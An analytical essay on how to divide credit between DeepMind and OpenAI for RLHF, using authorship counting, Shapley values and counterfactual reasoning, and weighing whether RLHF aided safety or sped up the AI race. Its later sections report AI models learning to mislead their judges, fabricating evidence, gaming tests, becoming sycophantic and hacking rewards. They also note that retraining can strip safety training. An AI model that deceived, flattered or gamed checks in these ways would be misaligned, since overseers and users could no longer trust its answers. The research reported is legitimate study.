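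### Would DeepMind alone have done it?

If OpenAI had never worked on human feedback, DeepMind could still have built the 2017 system. It had many of the world's best reinforcement learning researchers, and some of them had already worked on learning rewards.

It is unclear whether anyone at DeepMind would have made learning from human preferences a priority. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that there was so much to do, and so few people to do it, that he had to stop himself from trying to do everything. He was also interested in safe exploration, preventing side effects and protecting agents from attack. He described the joint paper as a small step in a direction few people had explored. Without Christiano, who had spent two years on the idea, Leike might well have started with another problem. It seems plausible that the experiments with games and robots would have come one to two years later.

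The delay would have been much longer for language models. Leike's team concentrated on agents that act in the world, and DeepMind did not publish a large language model until December 2021. GopherCite appeared two and a half years after OpenAI's first language results, even though DeepMind could follow OpenAI's published method and had hired Irving. Without either advantage, DeepMind would probably have taken longer. By 2021 Christiano saw OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as gradually converging on the same approach to safety, as he told AXRP. But they had been reading each other's papers and hiring each other's researchers for years, so their agreement is weak evidence of what DeepMind would have done alone in 2017.

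### How long the delays might have been

| What is removed | 2017 paper | 2018 agenda | Human feedback on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's three authors, from the 2017 project only | 3 to 9 months later | Up to 1 year later | Up to 3 months later |
| DeepMind's safety team | From slightly earlier to 1 year later | 1 to 2 years later, or never as a single paper | Up to 6 months later |
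| All of DeepMind | 1 to 4 years later, or never | 2 to 5 years later, or never | Up to 5 years later |
| OpenAI's work on human feedback, leaving DeepMind alone | 1 to 2 years later | 1 to 2 years later | 2.5 to 5 years later |

These ranges are rough judgements that nobody can test. The estimate of three to nine months for the 2017 paper is based on the count of person-months, with an allowance for the chance that a smaller team would have given up. The true figure would be higher if DeepMind's researchers did most of the programming, and close to zero if OpenAI would have replaced them immediately.

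The ranges for the agenda depend on how much its ideas overlapped with Christiano's and Irving's. "Later" here means that someone would have published a similar proposal, probably in several shorter papers under another name. If DeepMind had worked without OpenAI, Leike might still have written the agenda, but he would not have had amplification and debate to build on.

The estimate of up to three months for language models is the best supported, because OpenAI's researchers wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers alone, using the company's own language models. The estimate of up to six months without DeepMind's safety team is weaker, because it assumes that Lowe and his colleagues could have finished InstructGPT under another leader.

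## How large is DeepMind's share under different ways of counting?

DeepMind's share of the 2017 paper is between 29 and 50 percent when measured by its place in the author list. Its counterfactual credit, the difference its absence would have made, is probably much smaller, since OpenAI alone would probably have finished only a few months later. The Shapley share, another measure, can be large even for a lab that OpenAI could have done without.

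### Counting authors

The simplest method divides the credit equally among the authors. DeepMind had three of the six, so it gets half. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* quotes a 1981 passage in which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued for equal division. He wanted to stop scientists from gaining "false brownie points" by each taking full credit for a joint paper. He made an exception where there is evidence that the authors contributed unequally.

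For the biologist Nils Hagen (2008), in *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit*, the order of the names is such evidence, and equal division benefits minor authors at the expense of those who did most of the work. He recommended harmonic counting, which two other researchers had proposed in reply to Price. The first author gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Dividing each author's points by the total gives the shares. For six authors the total is:

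1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45

DeepMind's authors are second, fourth and fifth, so they have 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.95 points, or 39 percent.

This leaves Amodei, the last author, with the smallest share, which is hard to believe because he was the manager who persuaded Christiano to use real people. Hagen noted that in biomedical research the first and last authors often contribute about equally. To allow for a senior last author, Hagen's method moves the last author up to second place and splits the top two authors' points equally between them. Christiano and Amodei then get 0.75 points each, everyone else moves down one place, and DeepMind's share falls to 29 percent.

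| Author | Lab | Equal | Harmonic | Harmonic, last author equal to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | OpenAI | 16.7% | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| Leike | DeepMind | 16.7% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Brown | OpenAI | 16.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Martic | DeepMind | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| Legg | DeepMind | 16.7% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Amodei | OpenAI | 16.7% | 6.8% | 30.6% |
| DeepMind's total | | 50% | 38.8% | 28.6% |

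DeepMind's share is higher under other readings of the author list. If Christiano and Leike led the project jointly, they would split the points for first and second place, and DeepMind would have 49 percent. If the labs arranged the names in three matched pairs, the two people in each pair should get equal points, and DeepMind would have exactly half.

The decimals therefore overstate the method's precision. Nobody has measured whether a second author typically does half as much as a first author. Hagen thought explicit statements of who did what would be more accurate, but the 2017 paper has none. The result also depends on which paper one counts. For the 2018 Atari follow-up, whose first three authors were at DeepMind, harmonic counting gives DeepMind more than 80 percent.

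### Counterfactual credit and the Shapley share

Authorship shows who took part but not what would have happened without them. To work that out, let v stand for the value of what a lab or group of labs would have produced. DeepMind's counterfactual credit is:

v(both labs) − v(OpenAI alone)

The Shapley share comes from game theory, the mathematical study of how people compete and cooperate. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A value for n-person games* (1953). As Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained it, the contributors arrive one at a time in a random order, and each adds something to what the earlier arrivals could do. A contributor's share is the average of what they add over all possible orders:

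φᵢ = average of [v(Pᵢ and i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here φᵢ is the share of contributor i, and Pᵢ is the group that arrived before i. With two labs there are only two orders. DeepMind either comes first and adds what it could do alone, or comes second and adds its counterfactual credit. Its Shapley share is therefore:

½ × v(DeepMind alone) + ½ × [v(both labs) − v(OpenAI alone)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the joint result was worth 100, and that OpenAI alone would have produced 80 and DeepMind alone 30. DeepMind's counterfactual credit is 100 − 80 = 20, and its Shapley share is ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25. OpenAI's counterfactual credit is 70, and its Shapley share is 75. The Shapley shares add up to 100, but the counterfactual credits add up to 90.

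Now suppose each lab had been more capable, so that OpenAI alone would have produced 95 and DeepMind alone 60. DeepMind's counterfactual credit falls to 5, but its Shapley share rises to ½ × 60 + ½ × 5 = 32.5.

| OpenAI alone | DeepMind alone | Both | DeepMind's counterfactual credit | DeepMind's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| 95 | 60 | 100 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 95 | 30 | 100 | 5 | 17.5 |
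| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Counterfactual credit depends only on how well OpenAI would have done alone, so DeepMind gets almost nothing if OpenAI could easily have replaced its contribution. The Shapley share also includes the case in which DeepMind arrives first and OpenAI adds the last piece, so DeepMind gets half in the fourth row.

With two labs, the Shapley share depends on the gap between what each could do alone. DeepMind's share rises to 32.5 in the second row of the table because its own ability has doubled. In the third row, OpenAI is stronger but DeepMind is not, and DeepMind's share falls to 17.5, so being replaceable does not raise the share by itself.

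Other possible partners lower the share too. Shapley used the example of a market where some people own left gloves, others own right gloves, and only pairs have value. With one left glove and one right glove, each owner gets half of the pair's value. If a second person has a right glove, the owner of the left glove gets two-thirds and the other two get a sixth each. With three right gloves, the split is three-quarters and a twelfth each. Under perfect competition, the owners of the surplus gloves would get nothing.

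If OpenAI was indispensable and several groups could have supplied the skill in reinforcement learning, DeepMind was like an owner of a right glove. But the Shapley formula would give the same share to DeepMind and to a university group that could have joined but never did. This is an absurd way to divide credit, and the obvious remedy is to count only those who took part. Even then, the Shapley share measures what contributors were able to do, not how hard they worked.

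### The argument over shares

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the classic argument against dividing a joint result into shares. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform, where their combined weight raises the miners' lift. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five help the miners, an equal share is 20 lives each, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth person saves no additional miners by joining them, and the ten others die.

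One could correct the fifth rescuer's share by subtracting what it takes from the others. Each of the other four would have had a share of 25 lives and now has 20, so together they lose 20. The fifth rescuer's corrected share is 20 − 20 = 0, so they should go and save the ten.

Parfit then changed the case so that only four people are available, all four are needed, and one of them could instead save 50 other people alone. That person's share of the joint rescue is 25, which looks worse than saving 50, but the hundred miners die without their help. The correction this time is to add the 75 that joining contributes to the others' shares, which gives 25 + 75 = 100. After both corrections, each rescuer gets credit for the whole difference they make, which is counterfactual credit. Parfit concluded that people should choose the act that benefits others most.

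The same objection applies to the Shapley share if the calculation covers only the miners, because five interchangeable rescuers then get credit for 20 lives each. Defenders of the Shapley share reply that the calculation should also include the ten people. The fifth rescuer's share is then 28 lives for leaving and 26 for staying, which favors the right choice, but by only two lives when ten are at stake.

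Counterfactual credit also has a problem, which Nuño Sempere (2019) illustrated in *Shapley values* with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so it would have existed even if one of them had not invented it, and each gets zero counterfactual credit. The Shapley share gives each of them half.

Parfit considered a similar problem, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but both acted wrongly, which Parfit explained by saying that they killed him together. He defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the result by all acting differently. If either lab could have produced the 2017 paper alone, that group is both labs. If only OpenAI could have, it is OpenAI alone. Under Parfit's test, DeepMind's credit therefore depends on whether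 it could have produced the paper without OpenAI. The Shapley share also depends partly on this.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Sempere argued that the Shapley share is also better for making decisions. In one of his examples, two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each donor's counterfactual credit for the joint project is 15, so donors who maximise counterfactual credit choose it, and the total is 15. Each donor's Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who maximise their Shapley share choose the separate projects, and the total is 20.

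The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Sempere, pointed out that this fails if the other donor has already paid for half of the joint project. The remaining donor then chooses between completing it, which creates 15, and funding something else, which creates 10. Ord suggested treating anyone who has already committed as part of the circumstances and sharing credit only among those still deciding. When only one person is still deciding, that person's Shapley share equals their counterfactual credit.

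Some critics of counterfactual credit object that several contributors can each claim full credit for the same result. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* answers with the case of a donor who gives $1 million after one charity persuades her to donate and another tells her where the money would do most good. The benefit would have been lost if any one of the three had not acted, so each has counterfactual credit for $1 million. They did not produce $3 million together, because their joint impact is a separate calculation and not the sum of the individual figures. The defence works, but it also means that counterfactual credit cannot divide a result among its contributors.

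David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023) reopened the debate with the example of three COVID-19 vaccines. If three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of success, a given team has a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5 percent across the three teams, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. Manheim worried that funders who counted only the difference their own team made would invest too little.

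One reader replied with a case in which a vaccine is worth 8 and each team costs 2. The expected gain is the chance of success times 8, minus the cost:

| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 − 6 = 1 |

With three teams, each team's Shapley share is one-third of the final gain. That share is positive, so all three might go ahead. But the third team adds only 1 to the expected value and costs 2. Counterfactual credit is the better guide here, provided the third team knows the other two are going ahead.

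Another reader argued that Shapley shares are useful only for assigning credit, and that decisions need better estimates of how other people will react. Manheim agreed that Shapley shares shouldn't be used to choose what to fund, but he thought telling people to estimate better was unhelpful because it doesn't explain how they should cooperate. Most of the disagreement came from using one number both to divide past credit and to guide future choices.

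### Which measure suits which purpose

Authorship, along with any evidence of who did what, is the best starting point for deciding whom to honour. People deserve recognition for work they did, even if someone else would soon have done it. Newton still gets credit for inventing calculus, although Leibniz invented it too. A prize for the 2017 paper should therefore go to all six authors, though the committee might reasonably recognise Christiano as the leader. Counterfactual credit is a poor guide here, because it could deny everyone a prize whenever several people were close to the same discovery.

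The Shapley share is more useful for judging a lab's record over many projects. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and additivity. Symmetry means that contributors who add the same to every group get equal shares. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole result, so OpenAI and DeepMind cannot both take full credit for one paper. Additivity means that a lab's share of two projects together is the sum of its shares in each, so its shares can be added up across its record.

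The rule also needs figures that nobody has. In the illustration, raising what DeepMind could have done alone from 30 to 60 adds 15 points to its share, and there is weaker evidence for what DeepMind could have done alone than for what OpenAI could have. Shapley originally assumed that everyone measures value on the same scale, which is a strong assumption for a paper that some people value as safety research and others as a way to make better products. A judge of DeepMind's record should therefore check the Shapley share against the author list, which at least requires no guess about what might have happened.

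Counterfactual credit is the right measure for deciding whether to fund or join a lab. In one of Parfit's examples, a person can save either one man's life or another man's arm, but someone else will certainly save the life if they don't, so they should save the arm. Likewise, a funder should prefer a modest project that nobody else will support to an important one that is sure to go ahead without their help.

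The estimate has to use what people knew at the time. Someone considering joining DeepMind's safety team in early 2017 couldn't know that learning from human preferences would work, or that OpenAI would keep working on it. An extra researcher raised the chance that at least one group would succeed, which was valuable even if, in hindsight, OpenAI would have succeeded anyway. A funder deciding today needs a new estimate, because a lab that was replaceable in 2017 may now be the only one working on some other problem.

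### Crediting a person and crediting an employer

If Leike was hard to replace but would have done the same work at OpenAI, his own counterfactual credit could be large while DeepMind's credit for employing him was close to zero. DeepMind's credit as an employer comes from what it added to his work, such as a salary, engineers, expert colleagues and the freedom to choose a risky project.

Sempere calculated Shapley values for a similar case, in which an organisation has one job opening and three equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing useful. If the job produces 100 units of value, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets about 8. If there were instead one researcher and three equally good employers, the researcher would get 75. Leike described a shortage of safety researchers, which is a reason to give researchers most of the credit. But experimental safety jobs were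 scarce too, so DeepMind should get more credit than an ordinary employer would.

DeepMind's share also depends on who counts as a contributor. Manheim noted that the Shapley share is unique only after someone has decided whether to divide credit among groups or individuals. Suppose that the 2017 paper could not have existed without Christiano, Amodei and Leike, and that anyone could have done the rest. DeepMind gets half the credit if it is divided between the two labs, since each was essential, but a third, through Leike, if it is divided among the three people.

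Authorship counting has a similar difficulty, because researchers change jobs. Counting by the employers that Christiano and colleagues listed in the conference version, with Brown at Google Brain, would give DeepMind's owner, Google, four of the six authors and 52 percent of the credit by harmonic counting. Counting by later employers would give Anthropic 41 percent, because Leike, Brown and Amodei all went on to work there, even though the paper was published about four years before the company existed.

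## Is this credit for a benefit or blame for a harm?

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF has made AI safer, so DeepMind's share of the credit may also be a share of the blame. Critics mainly argue that the method helped ChatGPT succeed and so sped up the race to build more powerful systems. Estimates of that speed-up range from a few days to a month or two. Studies show that training models on human judgements makes them more useful but can also teach them to please people at the expense of accuracy.

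### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI helpers, to judge a system's actions by their likely consequences and train it on those judgements. He expected simple versions of this approach to have problems when people couldn't judge the consequences, or when a system behaved well only until it could overpower its supervisors (a "treacherous turn").

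He still thought researchers had to build the basic version before they could make much progress on these harder problems. Few people will work on the failures of a method nobody has tried, and building it shows which predicted failures occur. In his view, much of the earlier safety research dealt with problems that RLHF already solves, and would have been necessary only if RLHF had needed far too much human time.

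Debate and recursive reward modeling also need many of the same parts as RLHF, especially a way to learn a reward from a judge whose time is scarce. Christiano argued that practice with RLHF makes these more complicated methods more realistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that some of these plans were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants, and that engineers could reach them in small steps.

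The objection to the work's value that he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research began to work only after GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models. This considerably reduces the value of the early start, though the summarisation work and the contractors' training still gave later researchers something to build on.

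It is also uncertain how much researchers can learn about strong systems from weak ones. Christiano thought they could study a treacherous turn safely by giving a weak system an even weaker supervisor. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, doubted this in a discussion with Christiano in December 2022. Alfour expected safety methods that worked in the laboratory to fail outside it, and did not think bad behaviour in a laboratory would alarm people enough to slow development.

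### The case against

Before RLHF, chatbots often produced offensive replies. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argued that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept, and that its success helped start a heavily funded race. He expected later alignment methods to do the same, since each makes a more powerful system easier to sell.

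Nielsen's objection would hold even if AI systems always obeyed their users. He thinks the main danger is the destructive power that advanced AI could give people. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps only if everyone who has a powerful model wants it to refuse. Armies and intelligence agencies may not, and other people can remove the training. Nielsen cited work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

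That example is good evidence that safety training is fragile when anyone can download and retrain the model. It matters less for models that companies keep on their own computers. Nielsen's argument also applies to almost any research that makes AI do what its users want, including DeepMind's 2018 agenda, so it is not a reason to object to RLHF in particular.

Christiano thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will hate taxes more. He also expected faster later growth to cancel part of any delay, because the longer people underestimated AI, the more suddenly spending would rise once they noticed. He would rather see the first systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because higher spending leaves less room for a sudden increase. And he expected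 most useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, so extra years before then would be worth less.

Habryka, who had disputed whether RLHF was inevitable, also worried that Google and Microsoft were joining the race. He considered them less careful than the leading labs and thought competition between them would make AI harder to regulate.

Other critics said RLHF covers up problems, because training a model to stop behaving in ways that look bad may leave behaviour that only looks good. Christiano agreed that this could happen but did not think it made research harder, since researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a weak judge and check the results with a stronger judge. He expected companies without RLHF to use cruder fixes that would hide the same problems. This is a good answer for researchers looking for hidden failures,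 but it is less reassuring about companies, which may stop looking once users are satisfied.

### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. When UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

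Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He argued that investment also depended on GPT-3, the transformer, Google's decisions and many other things, and if each had an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later noticed a flaw in this objection. Independent effects partly cancel out, so a hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion typically move the total by about $100 billion ($10 billion × √100), not $1 trillion.

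Much of the remaining disagreement about money came from a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, which he guessed at $200 billion to $500 billion. His $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept such an increase. They still disagreed about how much time it represented:

| | Habryka | Christiano |
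|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's impact | At least half | Small, since imitation of good dialogues would have had a similar effect |
| Resulting speed-up from RLHF | At least 4 to 8 weeks | Probably days |

The last row is calculated from the other two, and neither man did that calculation himself. Christiano separately "wildly" guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020. Three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his guess that powerful AI would arrive a few days sooner.

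One reason for the gap is that Habryka thought the investment ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at very powerful AI than most AI spending, and so was three to five times as harmful per dollar. Christiano had estimated that a 2 to 5 percent rise in investment would save one or two weeks. Multiplying this by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which accounts for most of Habryka's figure. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

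Much of the remaining disagreement between Christiano and Habryka is about replaceability. Christiano thought ChatGPT drew so much attention because people had not realised how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward by a few months, so he wanted to ask how much investment had moved and by how long. He said he consistently gave more weight to underlying trends, while Habryka gave more to particular events.

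A critic told Christiano that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. He answered that doing things sooner matters. Earlier work can bring forward both harm and benefit, but not necessarily at the same time. Safety researchers could use RLHF from 2017, while the commercial effect came mainly after ChatGPT in 2022, when companies had their own reasons to develop it. This difference in timing is probably the best argument that the early work did more good than harm, though the argument is weaker to the extent that the follow-up research had to wait for larger models.

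Christiano's lower range seems more plausible for RLHF as a whole, mainly because chatbots would have improved and attracted money without it. But both men were guessing, and neither could measure the effect of investment on how soon advanced AI arrives.

### What training on human judgements does to models

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) gave the most thorough early account of the method's limits in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They separated problems that better practice could fix, such as careless raters, from fundamental ones that would need a different method or extra safeguards. The fundamental problems included that people can't judge very difficult work, that models can mislead them, and that one reward function can't represent a whole society. When raters disagree, training usually favors the majority and treats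 everyone else's views as random error.

Comparisons can also favour a mediocre action over one that is better on average. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always rate one kind of action 1. They rate another kind 10 in 40 percent of cases, but overlook its merits and rate it 0 in the other 60 percent. The first kind wins 60 percent of the comparisons, although the second has an average rating of 4.

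Some criticisms of RLHF turned out to be about models trained in other ways. For example, a widely read post on how models lose variety in their writing was about text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained by imitation. But there is separate evidence that reinforcement learning reduces variety too. OpenAI also found that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right.

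The clearest test of whether models learn to mislead their judges is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was right, or ten minutes to check a program. The researchers compared the same models before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
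|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points higher after RLHF |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but they had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, because the reward came from a program that imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But busy users often have only a few minutes, and nobody had set out to train a misleading model.

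Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has a similar cause. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the researchers worked out when training makes it worse. If training finds the best balance between the reward and the drift penalty, the new probability of each reply is:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". As before, ρ describes the original model, r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

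Suppose the original model agrees with a mistaken user 20 percent of the time and corrects them 80 percent of the time. The reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, and β is 1. Agreement then has a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and correction has 0.8, so the trained model agrees 0.54 / 1.34 = 40 percent of the time. Halving β raises this to 65 percent. If the reward model instead scores correction one point higher and β is 1, the trained model agrees only 8 percent of the time.

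RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the reward model has learned from people. To see which happens more often, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models preferred agreement, on average, for about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The researchers proposed subtracting just enough points for agreeing with a false belief to stop training from making sycophancy worse. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

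OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it had liked it. Its release process included no test for sycophancy. This supports the critics' worry that good ratings can hide a problem. However, OpenAI said its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until the new reward weakened that signal's influence, so the incident is better evidence against careless use of user ratings than against every form of RLHF.

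Overoptimisation, which OpenAI had seen in its summarisation models, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested it using a stronger reward model as a substitute for people's true preferences. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that performance by this measure could eventually fall even when a system just picked the highest-scoring of many replies.

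The newer alternatives to human feedback are also prone to reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that human ratings, AI ratings and automatic checks all reduce a complicated goal to a simple score. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a valid proof. RLHF therefore deserves less blame for reward hacking than it would if the alternatives avoided it.

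Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that a model that learns harmless-looking shortcuts can later deceive people more generally, and that this behaviour sometimes survives later safety training. If so, human feedback can't be relied on to repair a model that has already learned to game its training. Together with Esvelt's result, this suggests that preference training can fail either by leaving bad behaviour in place or by being too easy to undo.

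### Was DeepMind's part more beneficial than OpenAI's?

DeepMind's distinctive work (the 2018 agenda and the experiments on how reward models fail) leaned towards safety research. The company also kept Sparrow private, while OpenAI turned RLHF into the products that Habryka's estimate is based on.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes a distinction that the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, drew between the narrow use of RLHF, as in ChatGPT, and its use as part of a larger alignment plan. He thought the narrow use was not enough for alignment but that the broader use might help. The 2018 agenda proposed the broader use. If recursive reward modeling or something like it keeps future systems safe, DeepMind's work could prove more valuable than its small effect on current chatbots suggests.

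The best reply is that safety research and product development were too closely connected to weigh each lab's benefits and harms separately. Both grew out of the joint 2017 paper, so DeepMind can't take credit for the safety research that followed without accepting some responsibility for the products. By Nielsen's argument, fixing a model's failures also helps it sell. Even InstructGPT, a commercial product, took its aim partly from the 2018 agenda.

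OpenAI, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked, also studied failures. It did more than DeepMind to test AI-assisted judging, using language models it had built partly for products. In their survey, Casper and colleagues credit the robot hand that fooled its judges to Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind, who had included it in a collection of such cases, but OpenAI's researchers ran the experiment. DeepMind did contribute a good deal to this research, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the survey, had helped write the 2018 agenda.

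It is also not clear that DeepMind held back for safety reasons. Its plans for Sparrow seemed to change after ChatGPT succeeded, and its parent company was one of the two competitors whose race worried Habryka. A company that is slower to release a product is less responsible for starting the race, but it is still fully responsible for its decision to join.

The reply is stronger for the 2017 paper than for DeepMind's later experiments. Few techniques from those experiments seem to have reached chatbots, so the experiments probably did little to speed up commercial AI or to make today's chatbots safer. DeepMind's separate work therefore looks less harmful than OpenAI's, but much of its benefit still depends on whether methods such as recursive reward modeling work on systems more capable than their human judges.
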